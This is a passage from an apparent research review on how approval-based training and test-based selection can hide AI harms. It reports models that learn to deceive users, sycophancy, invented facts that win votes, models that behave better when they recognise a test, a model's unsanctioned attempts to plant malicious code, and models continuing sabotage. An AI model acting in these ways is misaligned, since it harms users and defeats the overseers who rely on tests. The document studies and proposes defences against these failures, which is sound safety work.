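With the booking assistant, the filter stopped the model from learning to falsely claim that a booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried that reading subtitles might be tiring. After the booking system failed, the model trained with the filter didn't mention the error. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a short film or a trailer before committing to a whole weekend.

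This is probably the clearest experimental example of the effect Wentworth predicted. The reviewer rejected an obvious fault, and training replaced it with one the reviewer tended to miss. But the new fault may well be less harmful. Someone who puts off buying a festival pass loses less than someone who turns up without a ticket, believing they have one. The experiment therefore shows that rejection can make harm harder to see, but not that it makes users worse off.

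In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the openly harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data also had limited effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. The therapy model trained with safety examples scored 0.06 on the sycophancy test, compared with 0.14 for the original model, so it looked safer than before this training.

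### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on outputs that won a vote, which is close to the simple filtering loop in the theory. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini then simulated an audience of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who each chose between two messages. The researchers trained each model on the messages the majority preferred.

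The audience saw the messages but not the sources, so it couldn't tell when a message contained an invented fact. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. GPT-4o, which did see the sources, checked the messages for five kinds of harm:

| Harm | Could the audience see it? | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
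|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | No | 0.9%, 1.4% | 2.3%, 2.4% |
| Invented figures in campaign statements | No | 5.7%, 7.0% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Invented figures in social media posts | No | 1.7%, 4.0% | 7.8%, 6.6% |
| Populist language | Yes | 26.7%, 30.0% | 23.0%, 24.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | Yes | 1.6%, 1.7% | 1.0%, 1.2% |

El and Zou also tried a second method, which trained the models to predict the audience's comments too. It produced the paper's most striking result, a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. The share of posts with invented figures rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

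Some of the smaller changes could easily be due to chance. The researchers evaluated each model on 1,024 messages per task, so the rise in Qwen's misleading sales claims amounts to about five extra pitches. They repeated GPT-4o's checks three times, which shows how consistently it judged the same messages, but not how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

Approval and hidden harm also didn't always rise together. After training on the preferred messages, Qwen's sales pitches won almost no additional customers but contained misleading claims more often. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained fewer invented figures.

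The results changed when El and Zou replaced the characters with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Harm fell in 7 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, compared with 2 for the original audience. Invented figures in campaign statements didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Only misleading sales claims and populist language rose in every combination. Voters can see populist language, so the experiment is no evidence that training favours hidden harms over visible ones.

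In one test, real people chose between sales pitches that Llama had written before and after training, and picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). Training therefore made the pitches more appealing to people as well as to the simulated audience. But the researchers didn't check whether people preferred the misleading pitches, and they note that real buyers can draw on outside knowledge and might punish invented claims.

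### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which real users' approval shaped a widely used model. In late April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

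OpenAI used user approval both to train the model and to decide whether to launch it. During training, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the launch, it gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

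Individual users could see the flattery but had little chance of recognizing the pattern. Someone who describes a quarrel and is told they were right can't tell whether the model would have said the same to the other person. They also can't see what months of such answers would do to them. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

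It is hard to tell how much of the problem came from the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift larger. It had no sycophancy test in its launch process and doesn't report how much sycophancy increased. It still considers the ratings useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

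The episode is good evidence that real users can approve of answers that are bad for them, and that a company can mistake their approval for improvement. It is weaker evidence about harms that stay hidden, because OpenAI recognized the problem within days of the release, some testers had already sensed it, and a suitable test before release would probably have found it.

### Separating hidden harm from lower quality

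Training for approval can increase the number of mistakes people accept in two ways. The model can make more mistakes, or people can catch a smaller fraction of them:

accepted mistakes = mistakes made × fraction of mistakes accepted

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 tasks wrong and reviewers accept 30% of the mistakes, so 12 get through. If training raises the number of mistakes to 60 and reviewers still accept 30% of them, 18 get through, even though none is harder to spot. If the model still makes 40 mistakes but reviewers now accept 45% of them, 18 also get through, but in this case training has made the harm harder to spot.

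Wen and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they had answers that neither the reviewers nor the reward models saw, and because they compared acceptance on tasks that the model failed both before and after training. El and Zou measured how often the models' messages were harmful, but not whether the harmful ones won more votes than the others. Training might have made the models more careless with facts for reasons unrelated to approval. Researchers could help settle this by using the recorded votes to count how often the audience chose a pitch with an invented claim over a competing pitch without one.

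Experiments with any reviewer also need to measure how often the reviewer accepts correct outputs, because clearer writing could raise approval of both right and wrong answers.

A more direct test would change only what the approver can see. In the booking experiment, half of the simulated users could be shown the error message. If the assistant learned to lie only to the users who couldn't see the message, the cause would be that they couldn't see it. If it lied to both groups, something else would be wrong with the users' ratings. Williams and colleagues didn't run this comparison, and it would make little sense in the therapy setting, because the users there approved of a harm they could already see.

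Chandna and colleagues made such a comparison by giving and then withholding the stories, but they measured only accuracy. The next step is to have people review the wrong answers from both models under the same three-minute limit as in Wen's study. If mistakes become convincing because the truth is withheld from the reward model, people should accept a larger share of the wrong answers from the model trained without the stories. If the wrong answers are equally convincing in both cases, then giving the reward model the truth reduces the number of mistakes but doesn't make the remaining ones easier to catch.

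## Rejecting and replacing whole models

If training on a reviewer's approval can make mistakes harder to catch, a developer could instead use the reviewer only to test finished models, discarding any model that fails and training another in a different way. The reviewer would test whether each model is aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as its developers intend and stays within the limits they set. The harm that the reviewer cannot see would then be a misaligned model that passes the test.

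### Selecting with a test or training against it

AI safety researchers have debated a simple version of this choice. Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training a model, and 10% of them would produce an aligned one. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer picks ideas at random, 100 models turn out like this:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
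| Aligned | 9 | 1 |
| Misaligned | 9 | 81 |

Half of the models that pass are aligned, compared with a tenth of all models. This share doesn't depend on how many models fail first, as is also true when resampling single outputs. The developer trains 5.6 models on average to get one that passes.

The developer could instead penalize the model during training for failing the test. Suppose every misaligned model that fails is very similar to a misaligned model that passes. Training will then probably make the small change that gets the model through the test, not the larger change that would make it aligned. If so, all 100 models pass but only 10 are aligned, the same share as without the test, and the test no longer distinguishes aligned models from misaligned ones.

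Driving tests have the same problem. If an examiner chooses an unannounced route and turns away everyone who fails, most of those who pass will be able to drive. But an instructor who drills a learner on that one route may leave them unable to drive anywhere else.

The 50% follows from the assumptions by arithmetic, but the 10% is a guess about what training would do. The penalty might make some of the 81 failing models aligned. If it aligned 40 of them, training against the test would match discarding and take one training run instead of 5.6. But the developer couldn't tell from the test whether this had happened, because every model would pass either way.

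### One cause can defeat every idea

The 50% figure also assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently of the others. In practice, the same people think of most of the ideas, and the models learn from much of the same data, so whatever makes one idea fail may make the others fail too.

In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. In a milder case, it is equally likely that 19% of the ideas work or that only 1% do. A random model has a 10% chance of being aligned in both cases, as before, but now each failure is also evidence about the rest of the list. The table shows the chance that the first model to pass is aligned:

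| Failures before the first pass | Separate chances | 19% or 1% of ideas work | All ideas work or none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 48% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 50% | 38% | 0.002% |
| 10 | 50% | 25% | Almost 0 |
| Average if the developer retries until a pass | 50% | 38% | 10% |

If the ideas all succeed or fail together, retrying until a model passes gives a 10% chance of an aligned model, the same as using no test. The test still helps a developer who stops after the first failure. That developer releases a model only 18% of the time, and half of the released models are aligned.

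Discarding also achieves little if aligned models are very rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%. Passing seven such tests would raise the odds to 128 to 99, or 56%, if the tests' mistakes were independent. But most of the AI judges that Iyengar studied accepted the same wrong answers, and alignment tests may likewise miss the same misaligned models.

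### What the developer does with a failure

Developers usually look at how the last model failed and change the training to prevent that failure, rather than picking the next idea at random. This makes discarding models more like training against the test.

In the example, 82 of every 100 models fail, and only one of those is aligned. Suppose the developer patches each failed model until it passes, without changing whether it is aligned. Then 1.2% of the patched models are aligned, compared with 50% of those that passed the first time. Overall, 10 of the 100 models are aligned, the same number as when every model was trained to pass. It makes no difference whether an algorithm or an engineer makes the changes, as Christiano argued in 2019.

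Patches can also fix the misalignment. If a quarter of them do, 26% of the patched models are aligned, and if half do, patching is slightly better than starting again with a random idea. Changing the method completely is close to starting again, while making a small adjustment aimed at the failed question is close to training on the test, especially if the developer does it many times. A developer who sees only "fail" learns little about what the test checks, but one who sees a full record of the failed run can learn exactly what to change.

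Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Alignment Forecasting* that repeatedly applying safety training after failures can overfit a model to the tests that found them, and might even teach it to hide its misalignment. They cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues as support. Their own experiments are about predicting misalignment from training data, so they don't measure how often repeated training has these effects.

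Learning from failures can also make the loop much safer if the developer uses the results to judge ideas instead of adjusting models. Suppose each idea produces either only aligned models or only misaligned ones. The developer trains three models from each idea, perhaps small ones to save money, and keeps only the ideas whose models all pass. If the test's mistakes are random, then out of every 100 ideas, about 7.3 aligned ones and 0.09 misaligned ones survive, so about 99% of the survivors are aligned.

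Repeating the test doesn't help if it misses the same faults every time. If the same nine misaligned ideas always produce models that pass, all nine survive along with the 7.3 aligned ones, and only 45% of the survivors are aligned. Reusing one test on successive generations of models carries the same risk, because developers usually build a new model with many of the methods that produced the last accepted one. A fault that the test missed once can then persist through every later round.

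### When training on the test pays

Keeping a test out of training preserves its value as a test, but that isn't the developer's only goal. By Bayes' rule,

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

In the example, this is 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, or even odds. Training on the test will usually lower the ratio of pass rates, because misaligned models learn to pass. But it can also make more models aligned, which raises the odds before the test. The result depends on the product of these odds and the ratio. If training lowered the ratio to 1, making the test useless, it would still work better than discarding if more than half of the models trained this way were aligned. At a ratio of 2, more than a third would be enough.

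Training a model to pass an honesty test most plausibly helps early in training, when the model may be too weak to pass except by answering honestly. If this creates a lasting habit, the finished model may remain honest even after it becomes capable of faking the answers. By then the developer can learn very little from the test, but training on it has already done some good. If early habits don't last, or if even a weak model can fake the answers, the developer has spoiled the test without gaining anything.

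Discarding models that fail a test can raise the chance of ending up with a misaligned one. Suppose a test fails any model that reports many mistakes. An aligned model with small flaws may report them and fail, while a misaligned one passes by reporting none. If misaligned models pass more often than aligned ones, the developer would do better to keep the first model than to replace it until one passes.

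The choice also depends on how many models the developer can afford to train. If the limit is three and the developer releases the third whatever its test result, the released model is aligned 23% of the time, not 50%, because more than half the time all three models fail the test. If the developer can afford only one model and will release it regardless, the test has no effect on what is released. Such a developer should care more about making the first attempt aligned than about preserving the test.

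### Fewer attacks and more awareness of being tested

All these calculations treat the pass rates as known. In practice, a developer sees only that a new model misbehaves less than an old one, which could mean that the new model is better or that it behaves better only when tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, faced this problem after an incident in July 2026. It was testing AI models' hacking skills when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The models had internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking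 were off.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5, ran the simulations, so nobody real was at risk. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and what reason it usually gave in its written reasoning when it held back:

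| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
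| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often and were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unprompted awareness, when a model raises this possibility by itself, from prompted awareness, when it recognizes a test after someone asks. Mythos 5 raised the possibility by itself in only 2% of runs, but identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked.

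XenoSpectrum's news report *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) contrasts two explanations for the fall, which could both be true. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized the test.

Test recognition could explain the whole fall only if Opus 5 recognized almost every test. Suppose Opus 5 never attacks when it recognizes a test, and otherwise attacks in 60% of runs, the same rate as Mythos 5. It would have to recognize the test in 98% of runs to bring its overall rate down to 1%. If it recognized the test in only 90% of runs, an overall rate of 1% would mean it attacked in 10% of the others, still a large improvement on 60%. The models' written reasoning isn't enough to determine which case is closer to the truth, since a model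 might recognize a test without writing that down.

A more direct approach is to change a model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test. Misbehaviour increased, which suggests that awareness had been causing some of the good behaviour. The paper's own thesis, however, is that models sometimes feign misalignment to please researchers, in which case a test could also make a model look worse than it is.

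A model can behave differently under test without planning to deceive anyone. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has merely overfitted to features of the test from one that behaves well there in order to pursue other aims elsewhere. The two behave identically during the test. Selection alone can make behaviour differ under test, as it did in Ofria's digital organisms.

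OpenAI's models went in the opposite direction, from no attacks by GPT-5.5 to attacks in 32% of runs by GPT-6 Astra. This is evidence against any general rule that replacing models makes misconduct less visible. But the increase is hard to interpret, because GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it believed that real people were at risk. However, Mythos 5 attacked real people in July while stating that they were simulated, so a model's belief that nothing is real offers little reassurance.

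A bad result also doesn't always lead to rejection. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), UK AISI reports that it tested the model before public release with its cyber classifiers (filters designed to block such activity) switched off. A developer who has these filters can release a model that does badly without them, and preventing harm then depends heavily on how well the filters work.

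Järviniemi and colleagues compared models that companies had already chosen to build, and they had little information about how the models were trained. Their results therefore can't show whether repeated rejection caused any of these changes. Models may also get the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because of practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

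A second experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues shows how much the result can depend on the test. They replayed the July incident in simulation from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, and let seven models continue. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, which had attacked in at most 1% of the 100 challenges, attacked frequently in the replay. They often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A developer who tested them only with questions, or only with challenges that started before any attack, would have seen little of this behavior.

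UK AISI found a similar gap in an earlier set of tests on whether models would sabotage safety research. In one test, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 began any sabotage on its own, so the two would have looked equally safe on that test alone. But when testers started them with sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did.

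## Ways to find and reduce hidden harm

A reviewer's record of acceptances can't show which harms the reviewer missed. To find them, someone with more time, skill or information has to check the outputs again. Once people can count the hidden harms, they can try to reduce them by changing how often the reviewer accepts faulty outputs, how strongly approval correlates with harm, how many attempts the system gets, or which outputs are used for training.

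### Auditing a random sample

The company behind the shop owner's AI could pick 300 programs at random from those its customers accepted and pay security specialists to spend a day attacking each one. The choice has to be random because complaints only reveal harms that somebody noticed.

Suppose the specialists find no harm in any of the 300. If the true hidden-harm share were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300. For p = 1% this is 4.9%, so the company can be about 95% confident that the share is below 1%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits that all find no harm.

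The bound covers only harms the audit can find. If the specialists detect half of the harmful programs, the bound doubles to 2%, and it still excludes harms that appear a year later. An average can also hide the worst cases. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, 67% of outputs accepted on the fifth attempt were harmful, but a random sample of 300 accepted outputs would include only about 12 fifth-attempt outputs, so it makes sense to sample those separately.

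Finding out whether training has made hidden harm more common requires auditing many outputs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, the company would need to audit about 2,300 outputs from each version of the model.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep such records for their own AI-generated research. The records would include what kind of review each output had, which defects turned up later, how severe they were and how long they took to find. An easier method is to count later repairs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) did this at a company that had told its programmers to double their output. When AI had written the code, the same programmer made a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often. But new features also followed 4.8 points more often, so the programmers may have just been busier. This method can't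 rule out hidden harm, because a leak that nobody discovers never leads to a fix.

### Planting known faults

If harms are rare, even a large audit contains few of them, but a tester can plant as many faults as they want. A reviewer who accepts 30 of 100 programs with planted leaks has a false acceptance rate of 30% for leaks of that kind. The test doesn't measure how often the AI writes leaky programs, or how often the reviewer misses faults that nobody thought to plant.

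Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that all of them missed were deletions, such as a missing statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Running the same model three times found no new errors, but adding different models helped a lot.

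The scores depend on which errors are planted. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models quickly found the errors, and making a harder set took several attempts. Litvak also didn't check how many of the reviewers' other objections were valid, which matters because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted error. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) therefore mixed 65 planted defects with 69 changes that had no planted defect. Its automated checks and AI reviewer stopped 64 of the 65 defects. They also objected to some of the other changes, mostly because of real weaknesses.

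Planted faults can improve a reviewer as well as test one. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. In another experiment, students looked for both T and O, and planting only one of the letters made them no better at finding the other. Practice on planted crashes may therefore not help a reviewer find leaks.

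Reviewers can learn to pass a test like this without getting better at finding real harm. Airports project images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage, and screeners who miss too many have to retrain. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these images. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of the images judged 34% to look artificial or to show an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener could do well by learning to recognize projected images rather than hidden weapons. The researchers didn't measure how often this happens, but the detection rate for real weapons may be lower than 88% because of it.

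Like planted faults, checks built from past failures cover only the kinds of failure people already know about. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that audits of one AI system blocked 87% of repeats of known failures but would have prevented none of those failures the first time. People looking at the system's outputs as users caught about 70% of the incidents.

### Looking harder and looking elsewhere

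The most direct remedy is to lower the reviewer's false acceptance rate, and sometimes more checking is enough. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs that might contain one wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one figure in the companies' accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine.

That works because a brief has a short list of figures to check, which a large program lacks. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes an AI-written version of "make", a tool that programmers use to build software. It passed its own tests and more than 20 rounds of AI auditing, but at first it could build little beyond a simple program. Trying it on a real project would have shown this quickly.

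One well-chosen check can catch more hidden errors than repeating a check many times. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) tested AI repairs to programs broken by changes in other software. Some of one model's wrong repairs ran without errors on a typical input, and the check accepted 51.7% of these. Adding a single unusual input to the check reduced this to 11.4%.

### AI critics

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained an AI critic to point out faults that human reviewers might miss. They paid programmers to hide bugs in code written by ChatGPT, then rewarded the critic for the kind of criticism that these programmers rated highly. The critic caught more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

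The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without the critic, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only the answers the critic flagged, not all "flawless" answers. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, but more than people working without it.

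Newer studies show that a reviewer can find a fault and still accept the output. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong software patches in one setting, and in 16 of those reviews it had described the defect. It may have treated the behaviour affected by the defect as something the task didn't require. For reviewers like this, a clearer rule about what counts as a failure could help more than getting better at finding bugs.

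AI help can also make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and detecting deception. Some people worked alone, some saw three possible answers suggested by an AI, and some worked through subtasks that an AI had mostly filled in. Three people's answers were combined for each question:

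| | Without AI | Three suggested answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | about 36% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans recognized | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

With subtasks, people did slightly better overall but missed 15% of the unsafe plans instead of 10%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have adopted a method that lets more unsafe plans through. The researchers caution that the comparison doesn't prove the subtasks caused the differences. But *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. On questions where the AI was unsure, its suggestions raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because people adopted correct suggestions rather than caught wrong ones.

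Whether people rely too much on an AI seems to depend on what it shows them. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and reasoning, but not when they saw only the evidence it had found.

### Saving experts for what survives

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses AI to decide which mathematical proofs are worth an expert's time. One stage divides a proof into parts and proposes as many possible errors as it can. A second stage judges whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Experts then review only the proofs in which the second stage confirms no such error. The method assumes that judging a specific objection is easier than finding one.

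The researchers set the filter to reject no more than 5% of valid proofs. On research-level problems, a vote among AI judges of the whole proof removed 35.9% of invalid proofs. Proposing possible errors and then checking them removed 58.0%, and training the second stage raised this to 62.3%. If 10 of every 100 proofs were valid, voting would leave the experts with about 58 invalid proofs and the trained method with about 34, alongside 9 or 10 valid ones. Most of the remaining proofs would still be wrong, so the filter saves experts work but can't replace them. The results may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the pass marks using the same proofs they tested the filter on.

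Using the method with stronger models, Nie and colleagues found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints they examined. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected.

### Repeated checking with regeneration

Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, combine retrying with a panel of AI checkers. The system writes an output, n copies of a checker vote on it, and the system starts again unless at least k approve. If each checker approves a particular kind of output with probability a, and the checkers vote independently, the chance that it passes is

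P(a) = sum from i = k to n of C(n, i) × a^i × (1 − a)^(n−i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers from n. The odds of a bad output against a good one are then multiplied by P(a_bad)/P(a_good), where a_bad and a_good are the approval rates for bad and good outputs. With more checkers and a suitable k, this ratio can become as small as one likes.

In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave in or made some other mistake 62% of the time. Individual checkers approved 20.6% of its wrong answers and 72.9% of its right ones. From these figures, Watts and Sokol estimated that enough checkers could reduce the failure rate to one in a trillion at 50 times the cost of an unchecked answer.

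The paper's experiments used a much smaller panel of six. Failures fell to 15.6% on the maths problem, and from 22% to 3.2% on a second task, in which a customer service bot had to keep a password secret. The formula had predicted 15.5% and 2.2%. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but the formula produces these predictions only for three, so the experiments probably used three.

The one-in-a-trillion estimate assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to fool a checker. Suppose instead that one wrong answer in 100 convinces every checker. Out of 1,000 answers, 380 are right, and about 6 of the 620 wrong ones always pass. At least 1.6% of accepted answers will then be wrong, however many checkers vote. That is 16 billion times the estimate. Raising the approval threshold above the rate at which checkers approve right answers increases the share of accepted answers that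 are wrong. If a very large panel has to approve by 80%, almost no right answers pass, and nearly all accepted answers are wrong ones that convince every checker.

Watts and Sokol's second estimate partly addresses the problem by giving each sampled output its own approval rate. It puts the cost of one-in-a-trillion safety on the maths problem higher, at 109 times that of an unchecked answer. But it can include only blind spots that appear in the sample. If a blind spot accounts for 1 in 100 wrong answers, a sample with 62 wrong answers has a 54% chance of missing it. Watts and Sokol prove that failures can become arbitrarily rare if some safe output has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one, but they acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when there are too many possible outputs to list.

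Iyengar's experiments showed that AI judges often share blind spots, and AI-written tests have the same problem. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) found that checking independently generated tests for agreement didn't remove enough of the wrong ones, because the mistakes recurred on the same problems. Using different kinds of reviewer should help more than adding copies of one. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of two AI models had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for people and a model.

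### Judging after the consequences

Some harms are invisible when the reviewer approves an output but obvious later. Waiting to rate outputs until their consequences are known can keep the process from selecting for these harms, because an output that looks good but turns out badly then gets a low rating.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training a chatbot to advise shoppers who didn't know the products' features, which the chatbot did know. In ordinary training, an AI model playing the shopper rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, and the chatbot learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution. In the alternative, called hindsight simulation, the simulated shopper rated the chatbot only after making a decision and learning whether the product met the requirement. False claims could still lead to a sale but no longer led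 to a good rating.

The researchers then tested both chatbots with 200 people. Utility was −1 for a purchase that didn't meet the shopper's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on the price:

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
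| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. On average, shoppers would have been better off buying nothing than following the other chatbot's advice.

Hindsight only reveals consequences that someone observes or simulates. Here the simulation included each product's true features, and the outcome was a simple yes or no. A simulation of the shop owner's program would need to include a stranger who edits order numbers, and anyone who thought to include one could test for the leak directly. Waiting for real consequences avoids the need to anticipate the harm, but by then someone has been harmed, and a slow harm may appear only after the developer has trained several new versions.

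Hedged and pessimistic selection also act on the link between approval and harm, by giving less weight to scores that seem untrustworthy.

### Limiting attempts

Capping the number of attempts per task keeps the loop from making most of its attempts on tasks where acceptances are least trustworthy, though it doesn't make the reviewer any better. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, unlimited retrying produced 661 good outputs and 339 hidden harms per 1,000 tasks. A limit of two attempts produces 537 good outputs and 98 hidden harms, and leaves 365 tasks unfinished. All but four of the unfinished tasks are hard, and they can go to a specialist.

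A limit on retries works only if the count follows the task. Otherwise a user can open a new chat and start from zero. The specialist should also see the record of rejections and use a deeper check, because the same check would have the same false acceptance rate. A limit can backfire because a reviewer who wants to avoid escalation may accept a doubtful output on the last permitted attempt.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a stricter rule for human reviewers. The reviewer checks one detail at a time and rejects the claim if any check fails or if the permitted rounds run out before enough checks have passed. They prove a limit on the chance of accepting a false claim. The limit holds whatever the AI answers, provided each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim and the reviewer's error rate has a known maximum.

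Their example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. If the schedule violates a quarter of its requirements, 11 accurate random checks leave a 4% chance of accepting it. But if it violates just one of 20 requirements, getting that chance below 5% takes 59 random checks, while checking every requirement takes only 20. Random spot checks are therefore much better at exposing widespread faults than at finding a single one. The guarantee doesn't cover a harm that none of the checks tests for.

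*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors select pieces of AI-written research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they can't, work on that piece would stop until they can. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release products and have to withdraw affected ones. These audits address the problem of people approving work they don't understand, but someone can understand a program well and still overlook a leak.

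### Keeping tests out of the loop

Developers could also stop false acceptances from becoming training examples by running a critic over approved outputs and correcting the ratings, as McAleese and colleagues' experiment with "flawless" answers suggests. The researchers assumed that better ratings would produce a better model but didn't test this, and they warn that a critic's consistent biases could also enter the training data.

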